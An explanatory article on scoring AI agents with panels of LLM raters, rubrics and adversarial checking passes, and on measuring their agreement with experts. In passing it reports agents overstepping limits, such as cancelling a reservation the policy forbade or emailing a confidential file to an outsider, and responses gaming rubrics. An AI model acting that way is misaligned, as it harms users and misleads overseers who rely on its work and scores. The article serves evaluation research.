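# Scoring AI agents' work with panels of LLM raters and an adversarial checking pass, and how well the scores match expert review

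## What a panel of LLM raters does and how its scores are judged

A panel of large language model (LLM) raters scores the work of AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which an LLM pursues a task over many steps, such as searching the web, running commands or editing files, and chooses each step based on the result of the last. An LLM rater, which much of the literature calls an LLM judge, is an LLM prompted to score a piece of work. The raters on a panel score the same work against the same written criteria without seeing one another's scores, and a fixed rule combines their verdicts. Some designs add a checking pass, in which another model tries to refute those verdicts before they count. Developers use the scores to compare agents, to catch a new version that performs worse than the old one, and to select examples for training. The scores are useful only to the extent that they match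 the judgment of qualified people, so anyone who relies on a panel has to compare its scores with those of expert reviewers.

### What an agent leaves to be scored

An agent output is the part of an agent's work that gets scored. It may be the final product, such as a report or a code change. It may also be the trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results, or the changed state of the system the agent worked in. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. Its trajectory can end with the message "Your flight has been booked", but success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

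A confident closing message can therefore hide a failure. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical case, in which the agent verifies the customer's identity, explains its plan and signs off politely, but the booking ended in an error. *GroundEval* (2026) gives an example from a simulated workplace. An agent had to find out whether a certain employee had created a wiki page on a certain date. It answered no and named a colleague's page instead, without opening the document that would have proved it wrong. Two LLM raters, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, then received only the question and the agent's prose answer. They scored it 0.9 and 0.85 out of 1, and Kimi-K2.6 credited the agent with having checked all the activity on that date. This is a single case, and neither rater had any means of discovering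 the error, but it shows why the evidence given to raters matters as much as the choice of rater.

A poor process can also produce a sound product. *AgentLens* (2026) examined 1,136 coding trajectories whose final code had passed its tests and classed 122 of them (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes", in which weak work happened to produce a correct fix. Whether a lucky pass deserves a lower score depends on how the work will be used. A team that only wants the fix can ignore how the agent got there, but trajectories collected as training examples would teach bad habits. Anthropic generally advises evaluators to grade the product rather than the path, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test designers did not foresee.

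### Why fixed tests and expert graders fall short

The cheapest way to score an output is to have a program compare it with a stored answer or run tests on it. This works well when a task has one correct result in one correct form, but many agent tasks don't. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts review 1,302 trajectories of agents that operate web browsers, and compared their verdicts with those of the official scoring rules for each benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that named Acadia National Park in a full sentence failed, because the rule required only the words "Acadia National Park". Across the whole collection, only 55.9% of the trajectories that the experts considered successful also passed under the rules.

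Such errors can change which agent appears better. On WebArena, one of the benchmarks in that study, an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL had a success rate of 29.5% under the rules, and one built on GPT-4o had 25.6%. The experts rated the GPT-4o agent higher, at 42.3% against 33.3% for the Qwen2.5-VL agent.

Numbers and dates cause similar problems. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found that exact matching penalised models that wrote dates in the British or Canadian style. Anthropic describes a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Claude Opus 4.5's score on that benchmark rose from 42% to 95% after staff fixed this and several other faults and gave the model a less restrictive software setup.

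Software tests are more flexible than string comparison because they check what code does, not how it reads, but they can also be flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 programming problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. The tests or problem descriptions were flawed in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution that gave the function a different name crashed. The share for the whole benchmark is presumably lower, since the audit covered only hard problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of all tasks in the successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. In some of those, the tests check too little, so incomplete code passes.

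A flawed test also misleads anyone who uses it to assess a rater. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) presents a judge that picks the best of several attempts at a computer task. The judge chose correctly on 78.4% of 159 problems, according to the benchmark's scripts. People inspected the remaining 35 by hand and found that many of the judge's choices were valid, but the scripts accepted only one predetermined solution. Counting those valid choices as correct raised the judge's accuracy to 92.8%.

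Some work has no usable test. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues point out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) that open-ended questions have no reference answer, and that older measures based on word overlap do not help with them. Quinn and colleagues describe a different obstacle in live business systems, where nobody should issue a refund just to find out whether an agent handled it correctly.

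Experts can judge nearly all of this, but the work is slow. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked three experts to review the work of three coding agents on 55 software development tasks with 365 requirements. The individual reviews took about 58 hours. Pairs of reviewers differed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements, so they spent another 28.5 hours debating their disagreements until they reached a consensus. OpenAI needed five engineers for every suspect task in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro. There is some disagreement even on the fairly simple question of whether a web agent succeeded. When a second annotator repeated part of the work for Lù and colleagues, the two annotators agreed on 89.3% of the trajectories. Because one expert's opinion is an unreliable standard, careful studies use the verdict that several experts reach after discussion, which takes even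 longer.

### The procedure from start to finish

One task in Zhuge and colleagues' collection shows how the steps fit together. The agent must follow a blog post to write a script that hides text inside images, save the images at 1080p in a particular folder, and produce control images that contain the word "FUTURE".

The evaluators first write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring the output. Here it has three criteria: the script follows the blog post, the images have the right resolution and location, and the control images exist and contain the right word. Other rubrics give some criteria more weight than others.

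Each rater then receives the rubric and some evidence, such as the saved files and the trajectory, and marks every criterion as met or not met. A criterion decision is one rater's verdict on one criterion for one output. The raters work separately so that one rater's early mistake cannot spread to the others.

Next, a rule combines the separate decisions into one. Verga and colleagues express this rule as a voting function applied to the individual scores. Microsoft's *Grader*, the documentation of a working panel tool, describes a simple setup in which the user lists several models, each model returns one independent verdict, and the tool either averages the verdicts or takes a majority and compares the result with a threshold. If two of three raters accept the resolution of the images and the third does not, the criterion counts as met under a majority rule.

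A checking pass can then follow, in which another model looks for proof that the panel's verdict is wrong. In the example, it could open the image files and read their dimensions, and if any image was smaller than 1080p, the verdict would change to not met. A fourth vote would not have had the same effect. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) likewise does not count extra model calls or voting alone as checking. At least one step has to obtain evidence, verify a particular point or reassess a judgment in light of another check, and the verdict has to take the result into account.

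*PReMISE* (2026) includes a compact version of the adversarial checking pass. Whenever a judge gives a response 7 or more out of 10, a separate verifier decides whether the score is "genuinely earned" or the response is gaming the rubric. Because the verifier examines only high scores, it can overturn undeserved ones but cannot correct scores that are unfairly low.

Finally, the evaluators sample the outputs, have experts judge the sample on the same criteria without seeing the panel's verdicts, and count how often the panel and the experts agree.

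The word "adversarial" has two uses in this field. Anthropic mentions software that stress-tests models through long adversarial conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour. An adversarial checking pass instead challenges a score after the agent has finished its work, to test whether the panel judged that work correctly.

### How the method developed

Zheng and colleagues made the first systematic study of single LLM judges in 2023. They had GPT-4 and other models compare pairs of chatbot answers and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. They also documented weaknesses that researchers have studied ever since, including tendencies to favour the answer shown first and to favour longer answers.

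In 2024 Verga and colleagues replaced a single large judge with three smaller models from different companies, which together came closer to human judgments on most of their tests and cost less than a seventh as much to run. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) reviews two systems from other groups in which models argue over a score. In DEBATE, a critic attacks the score another model proposed. CourtEval adds a defender and then lets the original grader revise its score. Both did better than single judges, but they were tested on summaries and dialogue, which are much shorter and simpler than the record of an agent's work.

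Also in 2024, Zhuge and colleagues extended LLM judging to agents. Their judge was itself an agent that could inspect the files a coding agent had produced and the steps it had taken. It matched the experts' consensus on about 90% of the requirements, compared with 70% for an ordinary LLM judge, and took about two hours to do work that had taken the human reviewers 86.5 hours. The models in all these early studies are long out of date, but the designs have lasted. A late-2026 survey by You and colleagues covers a large family of judges that gather their own evidence, although their gains over simpler judges were uneven on the benchmarks compared.

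### Measuring agreement with an invented example

Suppose a panel has made 100 combined criterion decisions and experts have settled the correct verdict for each. The figures below are invented.

| Invented data | Experts: met | Experts: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel: met | 57 | 8 | 65 |
| Panel: not met | 3 | 32 | 35 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The experts' settled verdict is that 60 of the criteria are met and 40 are not. The panel passes 57 of the 60, and the 3 it fails are false fails. It also passes 8 of the 40, and these 8 are false passes.

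Across 100 decisions, the panel reports a score of 65%, and the true score is 60%. The gap is the number of false passes minus the number of false fails, so it is a poor measure of how many errors the panel made. If the panel had made eight errors of each kind, its score would have been correct even though 16 decisions were wrong.

Counting agreement decision by decision avoids that trap. Panel and experts agree on 57 + 32 = 89 of the 100 invented decisions, or 89%. This sounds better than it is, because a rater that marked every criterion as met without looking at anything would still agree with the experts 60% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is a standard statistic for the agreement between two raters, and Verga and colleagues use it to compare their panel with human annotators:

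kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if they said "met" as often as the panel and the experts do but their verdicts were unrelated. In the invented data, the panel says "met" 65% of the time and the experts 60%, so by chance both would say "met" in 0.65 × 0.60 = 0.39 of cases and "not met" in 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14. Chance agreement is therefore 0.53. With observed agreement of 0.89, kappa is (0.89 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.36 / 0.47, or about 0.77, which means the panel's agreement with the experts is roughly three quarters of the way from chance to perfect. For the rater that passes everything, observed and chance agreement are both 0.60, so kappa is zero. Verga and colleagues treat values above 0.6 as moderate and values above 0.8 as strong, but note that opinions on these thresholds vary.

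Kappa does not show whether a panel's errors are mostly false passes or false fails. If the invented panel had made three false passes and eight false fails instead of the reverse, its kappa would have been 0.78, practically the same. Sensitivity and specificity measure the two kinds of error separately. Sensitivity, which some papers call recall, is the share of truly met criteria that the panel passes, here 57 / 60 = 0.95. Specificity is the share of truly unmet criteria that the panel fails, here 32 / 40 = 0.80. The remaining 0.20 is the false-pass rate.

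Quinn and colleagues argue that the false-pass rate matters most when a score decides whether an agent goes into use, because a false pass releases a broken agent while a false fail only requires another attempt. This argument holds for release decisions but is less convincing for rankings, where false fails can put the wrong agent on top, as they did when the web benchmarks' rules scored Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o.

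Sensitivity and specificity can also be used to estimate how the panel's errors would affect other agents' scores. If a weak agent truly met 20 criteria out of 100, the same invented panel would pass 19 of those and 16 of the other 80, and report 35%. For a strong agent that met 90, it would report 87.5%. A true difference of 70 points would shrink to 52.5. This calculation assumes that the two rates are the same for every agent, which may not be true of real raters. In the study by Lù and colleagues, a GPT-4o rater gave an agent built on Llama 3.3 a success rate of 27.6% on WebArena, while experts gave it 22.4%. For the Qwen2.5-VL agent, the rater's figure was 52.6% and the experts' was 33.3%. Sampling noise aside, no single pair of sensitivity and specificity values could produce both results.

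## Writing the rubric

Two raters asked only "Is this a good report?" may disagree because they value different things. A rubric reduces such disagreement by stating beforehand what the output must contain or do. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail. With a holistic rubric, the rater gives a single overall judgment. With an analytic rubric, the rater scores several qualities separately, such as accuracy and organisation. An atomic rubric divides the judgment into small statements that the rater marks as true or false.

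### From a broad judgment to criteria a rater can decide

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) presents 25 tasks in which an agent has to build a financial model. In one, the agent prepares a spreadsheet for the purchase of the video game company Electronic Arts at $210 a share, with 260 million shares. An evaluator's first draft of a rubric for this task might include the criterion "The purchase price is correct and clear".

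Raters would struggle with this. The criterion combines two requirements, so no verdict fits a workbook that has the right price but no visible calculation. It also gives no figure to compare with, and "clear" is a matter of taste. A better version has two criteria:

- The workbook shows an equity value of $54.6 billion (260 million shares at $210 each).
- The cell with the equity value contains a formula that refers to the share price and the number of shares, not a typed number.

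Whether a rater can decide these two criteria depends on the evidence provided. A rater with the workbook can decide both, but a rater with only a printout can decide just the first, because a printout shows results and not formulas. If raters would otherwise have only the printout, the evaluator must either supply the workbook or drop the second criterion.

Published rules for criteria are similar. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) want each criterion to have an explicit pass condition, test one requirement, and make sense without outside references or other criteria. *Xpertbench* (2026), ByteDance's benchmark of professional tasks, also requires each criterion to name the concrete content, format or reasoning that the output should contain.

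Criteria that are sound individually can still overlap. A rubric that rewards an answer for being concise and also for avoiding unnecessary verbosity counts the same quality twice. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) treats a new criterion as a duplicate if existing ones cover at least 70% of its meaning.

A criterion should also allow solutions that its writer did not think of. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) tell the model that writes their rubrics to include only criteria that any correct code change can satisfy. This should rule out demands like the unmentioned function name in OpenAI's audit. The instruction helps only partly, since correct changes that resemble the original developers' solution still score higher than other correct changes.

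Where a correct answer exists, the rubric should include it. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) removed parts of its rubrics while keeping the questions and answers the same. Removing the detailed criteria and score levels made almost no difference as long as the judges had the official answer. Without the official answer, scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. Many agent tasks have no official answer, so the criteria have to include the reference, like the $54.6 billion above.

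Yes/no verdicts are easy to count but don't show how serious a fault is. Parts of Krumdick and colleagues' rubric for the Electronic Arts task are graded instead. An output earns 50 points if it uses only permitted sources and labels them all properly, 20 if one label is imprecise, and 10 if several are ambiguous. In general, their rubrics deduct more for mistakes that would take a person longer to repair. However, graded scores can fall between the described levels. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), 47 of 1,440 scores did, and the rubric had no guidance on interpreting them.

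Some yes/no criteria are also harder to apply than others. *Autorubric* (2026) sorted 2,793 criterion decisions by keywords in the criteria. The disagreement rate was 27.9% for criteria that called for critical analysis, compared with about 21.5% overall. It was 36.7% for criteria with numerical thresholds, but that figure comes from only 30 decisions. This comparison cannot show whether better wording would have reduced disagreement.

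### Weights, negative points and the HealthBench score

Tkachenko and colleagues weight criteria by importance, giving 5 points to critical criteria, 3 to major ones and 1 to minor ones. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, experts chose nonzero whole-number weights from −10 to 10 and reserved 8 to 10 for content the response would fail without. Gerek and colleagues hide the weights from the judge to keep them from influencing its verdicts.

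Negative points penalise harmful or false content. OpenAI's HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, uses them in a scoring rule that *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) sets out:

score = (sum of the points of all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points in the rubric)

The denominator leaves out negative points, so a response that does everything right and nothing wrong scores 1. In an invented example, a user who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks about ibuprofen. The response warns of bleeding and suggests paracetamol instead, but adds that a few days of ibuprofen would be safe.

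| Invented criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Tells the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist first | +6 | No | 0 |
| Suggests paracetamol as an alternative | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| Claims that a few days of the combination is safe | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The score is (10 + 4 − 8) / (10 + 6 + 4) = 6 / 20 = 0.30. Without the false reassurance, it would have been 0.70. For a negative criterion, "met" means that the fault is present, so a rater that marks criteria as met too readily makes the score too low on negative criteria and too high on positive ones.

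A very poor response can score below zero, as one that met only the last criterion would, with −8 / 20 = −0.40. Published descriptions differ on how negative scores are handled. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* raises each one to zero, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) keeps them and limits only the final average to the range from 0 to 1. For three invented responses with scores of 1.00, 0.30 and −0.40, the first method gives an average of 0.43 and the second gives 0.30. HealthBench results are therefore comparable only if they use the same method.

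Weights can also magnify a panel's errors. In the invented data set of 100 decisions, all criteria counted equally, and the panel reported 65% when the true score was 60%. Suppose each of the eight wrongly passed criteria was worth five points and every other criterion one. The true score would then be 60 out of 132 points, or 45%, and the panel would report 97 out of 132, or 73%. Agreement and kappa would not change, because they count decisions, not points. Evaluators who use weights should therefore check the heavily weighted criteria separately.

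Whatever positive weights a rubric uses, an output can make up for a fatal flaw with many small merits. Krumdick and colleagues prevent this with a gating condition. A workbook that uses the wrong company filing or financial year receives zero, and nobody needs to grade the rest.

### Rubrics written by experts, by models, or by both

Rubrics take experts a lot of effort to write. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, and ExpertLongBench took more than ten hours of expert work per task. Expert rubrics also have faults. Tkachenko and colleagues left one benchmark's chemistry tasks out of their study because some criteria were vague and the requirements for numerical precision were inconsistent.

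Models can write rubrics cheaply. Gerek and colleagues have an agent explore a software project as it stood before a change and write criteria for that change, at a median cost of $0.25. A judge then scores each proposed code change for about half a cent. When one proposed change for a task passed the project's tests and another failed them, the passing one scored higher about 83% of the time.

Expert rubrics have done better than generated ones in direct comparisons. *RubricBench* (2026) contains 1,147 pairs of responses, with rubrics that experts wrote from the instructions without seeing the responses. Chen and colleagues report that judges were about 27% more accurate with these rubrics than with generated ones. They attribute the gap to generated criteria concentrating on format and length and neglecting unstated requirements, such as whether a task was feasible. The gap is probably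 smaller on ordinary work, because *RubricBench* deliberately favours pairs where the worse response looks better on the surface. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, also found that generated rubrics fell short of expert ones, but the models in those comparisons had no reference solution.

A poor rubric can be worse than none. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4o picked the better of two responses on the JudgeBench benchmark 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% of the time with simple generated ones, which is worse than chance. GPT-4o is an old model, but newer work also shows large differences between generated rubrics. In *RubricCraft* (2026), 42.6% of 312 wrong outputs passed under rubrics from a simple method, compared with 29.5% under rubrics built from several different attempts at each task, although the latter were much shorter.

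Tkachenko and colleagues' method, Rubricon, also learns from example responses. It needs no human ratings, only responses from a strong model and a weak one, and has three stages:

1. **Generate and select.** A model drafts five rubrics. Another model checks the example responses against every criterion, and Rubricon keeps the draft whose criteria best separate the strong responses from the weak ones.
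2. **Add.** Rubricon takes missing criteria from the rejected drafts and checks that the rubric covers every requirement in the task. A model then writes deliberately bad responses that the rubric might fail to penalise, and also a response that satisfies the whole rubric. A reviewer model looks for defects in the bad responses and omissions in the other, and Rubricon turns what it finds into new criteria.
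3. **Prune.** Rubricon removes criteria that evasive or weak responses can satisfy, and criteria that favour the weak model.

The selection and part of the pruning use the share of strong responses that meet a criterion minus the share of weak responses that do. If 80% of the strong responses and 30% of the weak ones meet it, the difference is 0.50. If the shares are 40% and 60%, the difference is −0.20, and Rubricon drops the criterion because it is below the limit of −0.10. This assumes that the stronger model's responses are better, so a criterion that only rewards one of that model's habits could survive.

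To test the method, Tkachenko and colleagues ranked eight responses to each task, once with the generated rubric and once with an expert one. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Across four benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.359 for first drafts, 0.408 after one round of adding and pruning, and 0.428 after two. The best competing method reached 0.393. Even the best generated rubrics ranked responses quite differently from expert ones. Tkachenko and colleagues advise evaluators to have experts review and improve the criteria.

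In *Xpertbench*, a model drafts a rubric from the task and an expert's reference answer. An expert then develops the draft into a detailed set of weighted criteria, and at least one other expert reviews the result.

*Xpertbench* also uses experts to show the judge how to apply the rubric, a method it calls ShotJudge. For each task, experts mark one GPT-5 response against every criterion and explain each verdict, and senior experts check their work. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives this marked response as an example before it scores other responses to the same task. The judge and experts agreed on which response was better more often than they disagreed, by 52 percentage points, which would mean 76% agreement and 24% disagreement if there were no ties. *Xpertbench* calls this significantly better than judging without an example but gives no figure for judging without one. Because every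 task needs its own expert-marked response, the method covers only 245 of the benchmark's 1,346 tasks.

### RAND's comparison of five methods

Once a rubric exists, evaluators can give it to a judge as it stands or have software rework it first. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five methods:

- **Single rubric:** the judge receives the complete rubric in one prompt and gives one score.
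- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric with more detailed rules, examples and a role for the judge to play.
- **List of items:** the judge decides on each required element in a separate call, and the results are added up.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model turns the rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria, and a program sets their weights using 85 synthetic examples.
- **DSPy optimisation:** a software tool called DSPy repeatedly revises the prompt to reduce errors on synthetic examples.

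The researchers used four collections that experts had already scored. They took 235 school essays from PERSUADE, 596 responses to harmful requests from HarmBench, and 48 long answers about biology from BioTAQ. The fourth collection, TwistDNA, consists of trajectories of agents that tried to order DNA through a supplier's software interface. The five judges were Claude 3.5 Haiku and four OpenAI models, namely GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini version of each.

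The measure was the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' score, as a fraction of the scale. On TwistDNA's scale from 0 to 6, for example, an error of 0.05 is 0.3 points. These are the errors of GPT-4.1, where lower is better and a dash means that the researchers did not test the combination:

| Collection | Single rubric | Metaprompting | List of items | Decomposition | DSPy |
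|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 0.134 | 0.131 | – | 0.136 | 0.202 |
| HarmBench | 0.098 | 0.436 | – | 0.235 | 0.469 |
| BioTAQ | 0.120 | 0.129 | 0.144 | – | 0.122 |
| TwistDNA | 0.038 | 0.133 | 0.086 | – | 0.188 |

The single rubric had the lowest error in 14 of the 20 combinations of judge and collection, including all five on HarmBench, and tied for the lowest in one. Metaprompting had the lowest error in two, by small margins. The list of items had the lowest in three, all on BioTAQ with smaller models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error there fell from 0.263 to 0.155. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle to consider many criteria at once. They also suspect that DSPy adapted its prompts too closely to the synthetic examples.

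Many of the differences on PERSUADE and BioTAQ are within the margin of error, and the study included no reasoning models, so its ranking of methods may not hold for current judges. The results also don't show that detailed rubrics are worse, because experts wrote the "single rubric", and for BioTAQ it listed up to 22 required items per question. The failures came mostly from automatically rewriting rubrics that experts had already written.

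*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested how well judges detect errors in the work of research agents. Judges were consistently more accurate when judging small parts than when judging the whole. The paper divided the agent's output into steps or passages, whereas RAND divided the rubric, which may explain why their findings on decomposition seem to conflict. Adding rubrics also improved every judge's error detection in final reports, by as much as 33.7 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the effect was mixed for the agents' intermediate steps.

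### FrontierFinance with and without the rubric

Krumdick and colleagues tested what a detailed rubric adds on much longer tasks, which took human professionals more than 18 hours on average. People graded workbooks from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and human experts on ten of the tasks. The LLM judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could read Excel files and search company filings.

In one condition, the judge gave a single score from 0 to 100, guided by a short prompt written by someone without financial expertise. The prompt asked broad questions, such as whether the formulas worked. In the other condition, the judge received the experts' rubric one category at a time. The judge's scores correlated with the human grades at 0.204 without the rubric and 0.627 with it.

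This is a large improvement, but the rubric's wording may not explain all of it. The sample was small, and the two conditions also differed in how the judge worked through the workbook. The human graders used the same rubric, so the judge without it had to predict grades based on standards it had never seen. Part of the gain therefore comes from the judge and graders applying the same definition of quality, which doesn't show that the definition was right.

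The judge also remained less reliable than people. The graders' scores correlated at 0.965 with the lead expert's, which is the expert ceiling, or the agreement that qualified people reach with one another. Krumdick and colleagues found that even with the rubric, the judge consistently overrated the AI agents' workbooks. Correlation does not reveal this error, because adding 15 points to every score would leave the correlation unchanged.

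### What a checklist can miss

One objection to rubrics is that good work has qualities nobody thought to list. Gerek and colleagues describe a rubric as a sample from all the requirements that a knowledgeable reviewer could derive from a task. Two experts working independently would write different rubrics. Suppose each writes ten criteria and six are the same. An output might meet five of the shared criteria, all four that only the first expert listed, and one that only the second listed. It would score 90% on the first rubric and 60% on the second, even if no rater made a mistake. For this reason, Gerek and colleagues compare raw scores only between outputs judged with the same rubric.

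It is unclear how much rubrics written by different real experts would differ. In *PRBench*, experts agreed on the validity of 93.9% of the criteria, but they were reviewing existing criteria, and a reviewer who accepts every criterion on a list might still have written a different one. Tkachenko and colleagues found that the example responses written by people in HealthBench do not score highly on the benchmark's own expert rubrics, which is a hint that experts do diverge.

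A shared rubric can hide such differences because it makes raters more consistent whether or not its criteria are the right ones. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), sharing a rubric structure alone accounted for 62% of LLM judges' total agreement. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) had a model clarify the wording of rubrics without access to human ratings. The judges then agreed more often with one another but no more often with people. Evaluators who revise a rubric should therefore test it against expert verdicts rather than the panel's own consistency.

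The objection is most convincing for work that has to be judged as a whole. In JudgmentBench, a study of expert legal tasks by Chen and colleagues, rubric scores had a rank correlation of only 0.150 with the true order of quality, while comparing two pieces of work at a time gave a correlation of 0.908. *SoK* suggests that persuasiveness and the weighing of arguments may be hard to score with criteria fixed in advance. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), a study of AI-designed learning activities, all the systems scored near the maximum on several criteria, although experienced teachers described differences between them in written comments.

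*SoK* proposes supplementing the criteria with either a limited overall score, with reasons, or direct comparisons between outputs, but notes that both ideas still need testing. Comparisons would help a team choose between two agents. The team would still need criteria with a fixed standard to judge whether either agent's work is good enough to use, because the better of two legal memos can still cite a repealed law.

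## What each rater is shown and asked

Whoever sets up a rater call decides whether the rater sees the agent's final product, its trajectory or the state of the system, and whether the rater also gets policy documents, reference answers and tools. They also decide how many criteria go into one prompt and what form the answer takes. Any of these choices can change a verdict, even if the agent's work and the rubric stay the same.

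### Final product, trajectory or system state

A customer-support agent that refunds the right amount but skips the required eligibility check can give the same final reply as one that followed the procedure. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) made 300 faulty runs by introducing a single fault into correct ones, and 200 of these faults left the final reply unchanged. An LLM judge that read only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of those 200 runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the original correct runs just as often because it had received the same text. Tests that use planted faults should therefore also give the rater the clean versions.

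When the same model received every step and an instruction to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of 100 correct ones. However, it often missed faults in the final reply. Some of the other faults were promises invented there, and the model reliably detected only one of the four used. The instruction mattered as well as the evidence. When the model was shown every step but asked only about the reply, it flagged the 200 faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than the correct ones, compared with 100 points when told to check each step.

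A trajectory can also lack the decisive evidence. For example, an agent may email a confidential file to the group its user named, when only the mail system shows that the group includes an outsider. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared a judge that read the trajectory with one that inspected the system through read-only tools. Both judges returned verdicts on 127 episodes in which an agent had caused harm. Both caught 66, the system judge alone caught 33, the trajectory judge alone caught 10, and both missed 18. Flagging an episode when either judge flagged it would catch 86% of these episodes, compared with 78% for the system judge and 60% for the trajectory judge.

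The combination also raises more false alarms. On 86 harmless episodes, the trajectory judge raised 6 and the system judge 14, so together they would raise between 14 and 20. Giving one judge both kinds of evidence worked less well than combining two judges. The judge with both missed more harm than the system judge did, and in one environment it made only about half as many tool calls, perhaps because it seemed to have the answer from the trajectory already.

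### A consistent judge that missed forbidden actions

A rater can also have the relevant evidence and still miss the failure. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, studied this with tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers, must follow a written policy, and can change a database. In one episode, the agent cancelled a reservation at the customer's request, although the policy did not allow it to. The conversation ended politely, and the LLM judge passed the episode.

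Im collected 2,160 episodes from agents built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. The judge, also GPT-4.1 mini, read each transcript twice and gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of episodes. The benchmark scores an episode by comparing the final database and the agent's actions with a stored solution, and the judge agreed with that score in only 56.2% of episodes. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed.

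Because a benchmark's scoring can be wrong too, Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes without seeing any automatic verdict. Im then weighted the sample to represent the whole collection. The benchmark agreed with the human labels on whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 81.8% of episodes, and the judge agreed with them in 58.4%. The judge wrongly passed the agent in 39.9% of all episodes and wrongly failed it in 1.8%.

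Self-agreement measures how much a rater's verdicts vary from call to call, not whether they are right. If the panel in the invented data set repeated all 100 verdicts on a second run, its self-agreement would be 100%, even though eight of those verdicts were false passes and three were false fails.

In 11 of the 120 episodes, the agent made a forbidden change to the database, like the cancelled reservation. Im gave several judges the complete transcripts, with and without the policy document. He also applied a simple rule that needs no model. It fails an episode if the agent changed the database when the task called for no change, or changed nothing when the task called for a change.

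| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| tau2-bench's own scoring | 0 | 9 |

The policy document hardly affected the two weaker judges, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol so strict that the model caught every forbidden change and also failed most of the correct episodes. Part of the difficulty is the policy itself, since the two annotators' kappa on compliance was only 0.31 even after they had agreed on a clearer definition. Labeling every episode compliant would have matched the final labels at least as often as any automatic evaluator did.

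The rule's perfect result is less impressive than it looks, because Im counted an episode among the 11 only if it contained an unexpected change, which is what the rule detects. Of all 53 episodes in which the agent made a wrong decision about changing data, the rule caught 24, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and the benchmark's scoring caught 40. Most of the errors the rule missed were changes that the task required but the agent made with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

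The rule also depends on knowing whether a task calls for a change, which Im took from the benchmark's stored solutions. For live services, he suggests specifying this for each type of request. That would not be enough for cancellations that the policy allows on one fare and forbids on another, because the rule would also have to take the booked fare into account.

### Checks that belong in code

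Code is the better choice when a criterion depends on a recorded fact, such as which tool ran, whether a file exists or whether a refund equals the authorised amount. It gives the same answer every time and costs almost nothing, and a polite closing message can't change the result. In *Can agents reliably design therapeutic antibodies?* (2026), LLM judges with tools to measure the required properties reached the same verdicts as programmatic checks, which suggests that the judges added little on those criteria.

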